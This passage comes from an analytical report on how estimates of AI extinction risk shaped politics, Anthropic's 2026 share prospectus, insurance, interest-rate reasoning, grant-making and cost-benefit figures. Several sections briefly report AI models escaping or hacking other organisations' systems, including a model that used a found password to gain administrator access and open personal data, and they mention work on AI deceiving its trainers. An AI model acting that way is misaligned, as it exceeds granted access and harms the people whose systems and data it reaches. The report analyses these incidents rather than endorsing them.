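The Care2 petition that credited the estimate to "AI insiders" seems to combine a 2030 date from Coxon, who gave no probability, with a number from Hubinger, whose estimate covers the ten years to September 2036. Neither man made the combined forecast. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a chance of only about 4% by the end of 2030. If most of the danger comes from future systems, as Hubinger's remark about existing models suggests, the chance by 2030 would be even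 lower. The headline also understates Hubinger's estimate by giving it as 10% instead of "more than 10%". By late October, 29,455 people had signed the petition.

Some critics instead turned the forecast into a threat, as the computer scientist Cal Newport did in the title of *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Many readers probably reacted similarly, because Hubinger works for a company building the technology he was warning about.

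Journalists also quoted older estimates alongside Hubinger's, which made the figures look like several measurements of the same risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed estimates from Hinton, Musk and Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cited the medians from the 2022 AI Impacts survey and described the higher median as close to Hubinger's estimate.

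| Estimate, as quoted that week | Figure | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Hinton, earlier | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | None given |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| AI Impacts, 2022, general question | 5% (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None given |
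| AI Impacts, 2022, control question | 10% (median) | The same, from losing control of AI | None given |

Hubinger's figure is one of the lowest in the table, but it covers the narrowest outcome and is the only one with a time limit. The same person could put the chance of extinction at 10% over all future time and at 1% over the next decade. Hinton's new comment isn't a separate estimate, since he was commenting on a number already in the news, and calling it "not unreasonable" is weaker than giving his own.

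Hubinger's estimate also looks high compared with forecasts that do have dates. A few months earlier, the experts on the LEAP panel had estimated a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. His figure was at least five times as high, even though it covered a worse outcome and less than half the time.

### Why this estimate moved politicians

Hubinger's claim was more alarming than the survey medians it resembled, which partly explains the political response. But few politicians probably compared the definitions, and other explanations have better evidence.

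The recent hacking incidents are the best-supported explanation, because politicians had begun to act on them before Coxon became widely known. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill after OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Casar had been questioning Anthropic since 10 August about three incidents of its own. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) also presents Coxon's warning together with the Hugging Face hack. These incidents gave legislators real examples of AI systems getting out, so they only had to imagine one doing much more damage.

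The posts also reached far more people than earlier warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the more than 100 million views of Coxon's post with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. These counts show that the warning spread, but not that its reach prompted politicians to react, because their reactions probably brought the post many of its later views.

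Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and others then repeat it for the same reason. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so a legislator cannot judge whether Hubinger is right from the size of the audience.

Some evidence suggests that the speakers' positions mattered. Sanders stressed that the warning came from "the very people building this technology", and Axios thought it became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it. Leike and Sharma had no serving head of alignment science to confirm their accounts. But a senior position can't be enough by itself. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development. That letter caused much less alarm, and it wasn't accompanied by a resignation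 or a single memorable number.

The short time span may also have helped, but this is mostly a guess. A risk within ten years falls in the lifetime of nearly every voter's children, so it is harder to leave to somebody else than an undated one. But none of the members of Congress quoted in the coverage gave the time span as a reason for their reaction. Researchers could test this by showing people the same 10% estimate with and without "within the next decade" and asking whether Congress should act.

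Voters were already angry about AI for other reasons. Lichtenberg cites polls in which a majority came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, and a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% worried about higher electricity prices. With elections two months away, a warning about AI was especially useful to Democrats, who could use Trump's dismissal against Republicans.

### Against interest, or marketing?

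Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at about $2 trillion. Hubinger, one of its senior researchers, had just told potential investors in a post that the company's future products might kill them and that it had no plan to prevent this. People rarely say things that damage their employer unless they believe them, so the post is good evidence that Hubinger was sincere.

Coxon could more plausibly say he had acted against his own interest. He told Axios, for its article *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned OpenAI shares, though he had accused that company too.

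Others saw the posts as marketing through fear, which people had already suspected of AI executives' warnings. In this view, the audience this time was investors, who may want to own the company that builds something so powerful. Public worry about safety could also make Anthropic's reputation as the most careful of the large developers more valuable.

This theory explains the first half of Hubinger's post better than the second. A marketing department might want to say that the product is immensely powerful, but it would be unlikely to add that nobody in the company knows how to control the next version. Anthropic's spokesperson didn't expand on the warning either. According to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026), the company promised to keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and expressed interest in working with the industry on the pace of releases.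 Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic planned the post.

A sincere estimate can still be inaccurate. Hubinger chose a career in AI safety, where high estimates are common, as the answers from the February summit showed. He knows more than almost anyone about how well Anthropic can control its models, so his account is strong evidence that the company has no plan for superintelligence, but he has no comparable record of forecasting disasters.

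### What the public polls found

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected one national poll from January 2026 and four from the weeks after the posts:

| Poll | Respondents | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
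| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should AI companies stop development, slow it down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% stop or slow down | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should they stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast", not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
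| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |

A majority already thought AI was moving too quickly in January, so the September warnings can't have created that opinion, though they may have strengthened it. Between the Fox and Economist polls, which both covered registered voters, the share rose by 12 points overall, 18 among Democrats and five among Republicans. That would be consistent with voters dividing along party lines after Trump dismissed the danger. But the questions were different, and the summer's hacking incidents also happened between the two polls. To measure the effect of the posts, a pollster would have had to ask the same question just before and just after 8 September.

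The CBS and Quinnipiac results show how much wording can matter. They differed by 22 points within about a week, far more than sampling error could explain. Quinnipiac gave a good reason, evaluating safety, for stopping or slowing down, but no reason for the other two options. A senator claiming overwhelming support for a slowdown will quote the 77%, and an opponent can reply that most Republicans in the CBS poll didn't want one.

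None of these five questions mentions extinction, so the answers could equally come from people who fear for their jobs. CBS also asked about harm in the same poll, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Neither party had much of an advantage on the issue. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 31% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll approved of Trump's handling of AI and 39% trusted neither party to do better than the other.

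### What had changed by early December

The first new law came a day after Coxon's resignation but was unrelated to it. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California law that sets rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Reuters described it as the first of its kind in any state. The legislature had passed it by the end of its session on 31 August, before either man posted anything.

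Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were still writing a bill on AI safety in September. Thune had said in July, before the posts, that it would cover "catastrophic risks". Congress does not appear to have passed that bill, or any other law in response to the warnings, by early December. The Trump administration was still rejecting a slowdown in mid-October. The commitments to admit outside evaluators were voluntary, and the companies could withdraw them.

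Many Democrats described AI as a task for 2027, if they won a majority in at least one chamber. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

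## Company safety decisions, securities filings and insurance

Without a new federal law, AI companies still largely decide for themselves when a model needs stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic based one such decision mainly on a poll of 16 employees.

### A poll of 16 employees

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must do more to show that a model is safe. One threshold concerned whether a model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The company had tests for this, but most had become too easy for its models, so it relied on asking staff. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document published with that model in May 2025, already included a section on an internal survey.

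The evaluator METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the 2026 poll. Respondents estimated whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven of the 16 respondents chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

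Anthropic then messaged those five directly. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote that an accurate summary would be that fifteen people were below 50% after the follow-up and one had not answered directly.

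Anthropic was using the result to argue that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but even fifteen clear answers would have given that argument very little support. The result would be the same whether all fifteen people put the chance at 1% or at 49%. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

It was reasonable to check whether people had understood the question, but Anthropic checked only the five of sixteen whose answers implied danger. Asking all sixteen again would have been fairer, because if several of the five had misread the question, some of the other eleven probably had too, and following up with them might have moved answers in the opposite direction. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

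The wording also hinted at the expected answer. Respondents read in the opening line that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Employees have an interest in giving answers that let their company release its product, although many joined because they worry about safety.

A larger sample would have helped only a little, because people can all be wrong in the same way about how useful AI is to them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower.

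METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly for different reasons, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR also objected to the threshold, because an AI that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction would not have replaced the researchers but could still speed up progress enormously.

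### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's current policy covers that possibility. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is a model that could stand in for all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it, but AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it.

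In August 2026 Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

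METR also published its own measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's evidence included employee surveys and about 15 interviews, so the assessment still relied partly on staff opinion, but now along with much other evidence.

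On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

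The interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 and the threshold was 2, so the benchmark data could not show whether the true value was above or below the threshold. Relying on expectations is sensible here, because benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for proof will act late. Outsiders then need to see the forecasts, but METR could not publish them. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

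The word "expect" also doesn't specify how likely a doubling must be, so two managers who both put the chance at 40% could disagree about whether they expect it.

When the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for the company to keep closer records of critical AI work, pursue ambitious security research and systematically check whether its models behave as intended. It does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. The policy has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

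The company's interests were also less clear than in the February poll. A crossed threshold brings extra safety work, but it is also evidence to investors that research is getting faster. The shares began trading nine days after the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads AI-accelerated research as the company's core business plan.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public for the first time must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on a form called an S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, lists among its risks that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

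*Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026) quotes the full sentence, which gives no probability or date. The sentence attributes the concern to people "within our organization" and to outside researchers, regulators and others, without stating whether Anthropic shares it. Less than two months earlier, Evan Hubinger had published his estimate of more than 10%. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) cites Dario Amodei's 10–25%, but the prospectus sentence includes neither figure.

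Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the filing's risk factors the wildest ever to appear in such a document. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger, since it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Both have a point, because it is extraordinary for a prospectus to mention extinction, but the sentence that does so is much milder than what Anthropic's own safety staff had written in public.

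The length of Anthropic's risk section is a poor guide to how much it says about AI risk, because much of it covers ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for computing power. According to Mills, the section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, compares Anthropic's 93 pages of risks with 38 in the filing of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

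The more useful passages describe actual incidents. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. An investor can ask what such an incident would cost and how the company has since changed its tests.

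Extinction, by contrast, has to be described as a business risk to fit in a securities filing. Ortutay quotes a warning that models might develop faster than safety measures, which could lead to incidents, regulation or reputational harm and "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to anyone other than investors, and argues for a second kind of prospectus, addressed to the public, which securities law doesn't require.

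### Why the warning has no number

US rules require a company to describe the important factors that make its shares risky, but not to estimate their probability. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of a possible event depends on both its probability and its size. Even a very small probability of human extinction is therefore enough to make the risk important. A company would have to include the same warning whether its management put the risk at 0.01% or 25%, so readers can't infer management's estimate from the filing.

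Adding a probability to a risk warning would mostly create legal danger for the company. Buyers can sue over a misleading statement in a registration statement, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Congress gave companies some protection for forecasts, but not in initial public offerings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that an honest opinion can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. A company that printed "10%" would therefore have to explain where the figure came from and how far its own experts disagreed. If it gives the warning without a number, it still discloses the risk and avoids claims that it got the odds wrong.

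The State of AI, a commentary site, argued before the filing that a risk factor, unlike an interview, is a legal representation of what management believes could go wrong. Disclosing a concern this way makes it hard for Anthropic to deny later that it knew of it. The disclosure doesn't show that management considers extinction likely, since lawyers have good reason to include even remote risks.

Changes between versions of a filing can reveal more than the word "existential" does. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. Zinner found that a week later the company added that this had already happened. Courts have let investors sue companies that described a problem as hypothetical after it had occurred, so companies have a strong legal reason to make such corrections. The new wording gave readers a fact about Anthropic's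 ability to monitor itself.

Direct Message News reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the price closed 17% higher on the first day. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked for more scrutiny before the risks became "intertwined with the public capital markets". No public document shows that an expert's estimate of extinction risk led any investor to buy the shares, decline them or offer less.

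### Where AI ranks among business risks

Boards more often encounter AI risk in annual rankings. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January, more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other organisations rated the severity of 33 global risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten.

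In the same month, AI came second in the *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026*, up from tenth a year earlier. The insurer Allianz had asked 3,338 people, mostly risk managers, brokers and other insurance specialists, to choose the most important risks to business. Cyber incidents came first with 42%, and 32% chose AI.

A director could therefore tell the board that experts rank AI second or 30th, depending on the survey. The Forum asked how severe each risk would be for the world, whereas Allianz asked which risks matter most to companies. Allianz's category includes trouble introducing AI and legal liability for its mistakes, both of which can harm a company without threatening civilisation. The Forum's category is broad enough to include job losses and extinction, but misinformation is a separate entry, which ranked second over the two-year horizon.

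Neither ranking contains a probability, and Allianz's 32% could rise simply because more companies started using AI. A board can use the rankings to decide what to discuss at a meeting, but not how much to spend. AI's jump from 30th to fifth in the Forum's ranking suggests that respondents expect it to become more dangerous with time.

### How insurers treat AI

Insurers have to put an amount on the risk. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise.

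In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from certain policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

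Other insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla offers policies through the Lloyd's market that pay if a customer's AI performs worse than expected. These insurers examine the system first and work from measured error rates, so they do not need anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk. No public document connects their prices, or the exclusions, to such an estimate from experts.

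Insurers worry most about many customers having the same accident at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, about 100 customers will claim, and total losses will nearly always be between $70 million and $130 million. If all the customers use the same AI model and any fault hits all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The expected loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but only the independent losses are easy to insure.

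This insurer would get only the 1% figure from a survey on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. It would learn more by asking how many companies depend on the same few models and how quickly a fault would spread. The risk of extinction should not raise the premium, because no one would survive to make a claim.

### What interest rates could reveal

If experts are right that AI may kill everyone, the risk lowers the value of all future money. Economists therefore look for it in interest rates, which are the price of having money now instead of later. They don't look for it in differences between share prices, because extinction would make a share in Anthropic and a share in a supermarket equally worthless.

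A standard simplified formula is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's ordinary impatience, *δ* is the yearly probability of extinction, *g* is the expected growth in consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People have less reason to save if they may not be alive next year or if they expect to be much richer, so in either case they demand a higher interest rate.

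*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses this reasoning to argue that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, whether good or bad, because real interest rates would be high if they did. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish developed the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024). They found that real interest rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth, which supports the part of the formula about *g*, but there is no comparable record for extinction.

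Converting expert estimates into yearly risks shows how small a signal the formula predicts. These figures assume that the risk is the same every year:

| Estimate | Addition to the interest rate |
|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% within ten years (he said more) | 1.05 percentage points |
| AI Impacts, 2023: median of 5% within 100 years, including disempowerment | 0.05 points |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament: 3% by 2100 | 0.04 points |
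| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005 points |

Government bond yields often move by 0.05 percentage points in a day, so nobody could detect the effect of the survey estimates on them. An effect as large as Hubinger's might be visible, but expectations of growth could easily obscure it. If *θ* is 1, expecting consumption to grow by 5% a year instead of 2% adds three percentage points to interest rates. High rates would therefore not show that investors fear AI. Low rates are better evidence that investors expect neither a boom nor a disaster, though central banks, government borrowing and many other factors also affect rates.

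In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors either lowered their expectations for growth or came to think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or limitless abundance, were less likely. More powerful models seem unlikely to have reassured investors about extinction, and two years contain few major releases, so other news may explain some of the movement. The result doesn't show that investors adopted the estimates of worried experts.

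### Why extinction is hard to trade on

Markets usually correct a wrong price because someone who notices it can make money, but a person who correctly bets on extinction can't collect. Someone convinced that the world will end in ten years could borrow as much as possible and spend it now, but lenders will want repayments long before then, and the borrower will be ruined if the world survives.

A trader who expects an AI catastrophe could profit if other investors become afraid before it happens. The trader could bet against a 30-year bond that pays a single sum at maturity. If fear of AI then raised the bond's yield by one percentage point, its price would fall by about a quarter, and the trader would have time to spend the gain. But the bet depends on what other investors come to believe. If they stay calm until the catastrophe, the trader loses money every year despite forecasting it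 correctly.

Prediction markets have the same defect. A contract could pay one dollar in 2036 if AI has not killed everyone by then. A buyer who thinks extinction has a 50% chance should still treat it much like an ordinary savings bond, because it pays in every future where the buyer could spend the dollar. Its price would therefore be almost useless for estimating the risk.

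## Grant-making and cost-benefit calculations

The probability of extinction can't be inferred from market prices, so anyone who wants to use it in a budget has to choose a figure. Few organisations have done so publicly. The clearest example is a charitable fund that published its estimates in 2022 and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it to change them.

### The Future Fund's published probabilities

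The Future Fund belonged to the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and treated AI as one of its top priorities. In September 2022 its head, Nick Beckstead, wrote that this interest depended on "very difficult judgment calls" that outsiders had not examined enough. He strongly suspected that the fund was wrong in at least one way. It might be worrying too much about AI, too little, or about the wrong parts of the problem, and the answer could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund therefore put prices on changes to its estimates:

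| Estimate | Published figure | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No such prize |

The 15% is conditional on AGI arriving. If the same figure applies to AGI that arrives by 2043, the fund's estimates implied a 3% chance (20% × 15%) that AGI would arrive by that date and such a catastrophe would follow.

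Beckstead called the figures "fair betting odds" and noted that they were his own, not necessarily his team's. He based them on reports for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and on his own judgement, not on surveys. A survey would not have settled the matter. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey question that assumed human-level machines, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 14% and the median was 5%. A funder would have stayed close to 15% by adopting the mean but dropped below the 7% threshold by adopting the median.

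The thresholds are more informative than the estimates because they show how precise the fund needed to be. Beckstead did not expect the fund's thinking to change significantly anywhere between 7% and 35%, a fivefold range. But he didn't publish what the fund would spend at either threshold, so outsiders could see the probability but not how it affected the budget.

The fund was also to judge whether its own views had changed. To reassure sceptics, it planned to let a panel of superforecasters award at least $200,000 to an entry that the fund had wrongly passed over. None of this happened, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, about six weeks before the deadline. The team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

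### Open Philanthropy's contest

Ten days after the bankruptcy filing, Open Philanthropy said it would hold its own contest. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised that work posted since the Future Fund announced its contest would be eligible. Open Philanthropy (2023) called the new contest the "spiritual successor" to the old one and offered $225,000 in total, less than half of one large Future Fund prize. It asked for new considerations about AI timelines and risk, and did not tie the prizes to probabilities.

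Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for arguing that interest rates show investors don't expect transformative AI soon. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution gives no evidence that AI systems will suddenly become both far more capable and misaligned. David Wheaton won a second-place prize for an essay that put the chance that AI would by default deceive its trainers about its goals at under 1%.

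At least five of the six winning entries argued against short timelines or against a reason to fear AI, though the judges did not endorse every winning argument. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its report on the 2022 tournament, whose results it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute. It is a good sign when a funder pays people to challenge its views, but Schukraft's announcement includes no probability estimates from before or after the contest, so outsiders cannot tell whether any entry changed them.

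### How a summary turned 18.7% into 1.6%

One of the third prizes went to Alex Bates for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), originally an entry for the Future Fund. Bates used a model by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, in which a catastrophe requires six things to happen. For example, safe systems must be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and a misbehaving system must gain enough power to overcome humanity. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%. Their product is 18.7%, a little above the Future Fund's 15%.

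Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Because no answer can exceed 100%, a single low answer keeps the whole product low. About half of the results were therefore below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 results was 1.6%.

The fall from about 18.7% to 1.6% comes from summarising the results with a different kind of average, not from taking uncertainty into account. If a computer draws a value for each step independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the random draws leave the mean at about 18.7%.

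The ordinary mean is usually the right average for a budget. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. The mean is about 15%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 2%. An insurer covering 1,000 separate risks like this would expect about 150 claims, and would go bankrupt if it used the geometric mean and set premiums to cover only 20. The geometric mean is easier to justify when the goal is to combine several people's forecasts. Bates's simulation mixes the two problems because it treats disagreement between respondents as uncertainty about the true level of risk.

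The simulation also combines one person's estimate for the first step with someone else's for the fifth. People who think AI is hard to make safe probably also think it is hard to contain, and random mixing removes that correlation. When Bates asked respondents for the overall risk directly, their average was 23.2%. Correlated answers could explain why this is higher than 18.7%, although people may also just be bad at multiplying. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" to such correlations.

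Bates's advice to funders is more reliable than the 1.6% estimate. If the risk is probably below 3% but might be above 50%, finding out which is true is worth a lot of money, because the two cases call for different policies. Society might give up much of AI's economic benefit if the risk is high, but treat AI roughly as it treats natural pandemics if the risk is low. Bates thought research on whether people could contain a hostile AI would help most in distinguishing the two cases. Bates also wrote that most measures that were worth their cost before the essay would remain so after it.

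### How Coefficient Giving explains its spending

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, explains its AI grants without citing any probability. The page for its earlier programme, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed more than 310 grants worth over $450 million and justified them by the speed of AI progress and by "potentially catastrophic effects". The current page, *Navigating Transformative AI*, lists over 570 grants and adds that "many experts think" AI could endanger human civilisation.

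In a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy* page, the links in those three words all went to signed statements: the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, a call for international "red lines" on AI, and a declaration from a meeting of scientists in Shanghai. None went to a survey, although Open Philanthropy had paid for AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The statements are enough to support the page's claim that many experts are worried, but they don't explain why the fund spends hundreds of millions and not ten times more or less.

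Staffing and donors' wealth seem to limit the budget more than the estimate of risk does. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a shortage of grant-making staff, and teams that hedge across different possible dates for transformative AI. Because there are too few people to assess applications, raising the estimated risk from 5% to 10% would not by itself double the number of grants. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it was on track to direct $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. The same article warned that funding for AI safety, which depends on donors' wealth, could fall if AI companies' share prices do.

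Grant-makers may make calculations they don't publish. The known exception is Matt Clancy's report on the returns to science, which used the tournament's forecasts about pandemics.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments publish these calculations more often, since US agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. They count deaths as a cost using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying.

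The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the value of a statistical life with an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This isn't what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Economists estimate the figure from surveys, the extra wages in dangerous jobs, and what people spend on things like smoke alarms. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million.

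Suppose that AI might kill everyone in the United States. At $10 million each, the loss of 340 million people comes to $3.4 quadrillion. A government programme would remove 2% of the risk, so that a risk of 5%, for example, would fall to 4.9%. The programme's value is

risk × 2% × $3.4 quadrillion.

| Risk of extinction | Value of the programme | Value per American |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey) | $3.4 trillion | $10,000 |
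| 0.38% (superforecasters' median in 2022) | $258 billion | $760 |
| 0.01% | $6.8 billion | $20 |

If the programme costs $100 billion, or about $294 per American, it breaks even at a risk of about 0.15% ($100 billion divided by 2% of $3.4 quadrillion). The researchers' and superforecasters' medians differ by a factor of 13, but both are above 0.15%, so the government could fund the programme without deciding which group is right. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% should oppose it, because that is below the break-even point.

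The break-even probability changes with the cost and with the share of the risk that the programme removes:

| Cost | Removes 2% of the risk | Removes 0.2% | Removes 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.0015% | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| $100 billion | 0.15% | 1.5% | 15% |
| $1 trillion | 1.5% | 15% | Never worth it |

A $1 billion programme that removes 2% of the risk is worth its cost at almost any expert estimate of that risk. Whether the $100 billion programme is worth its cost depends on both the risk estimate and the share of the risk it removes. If it removes 0.2%, it is worth its cost at the researchers' estimate of 5% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. If it removes 0.02%, it is worth its cost only at estimates as high as those of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, whose median was 25% (for all causes). Nobody has measured the 2% reduction, and the surveys of extinction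 risk didn't ask about it.

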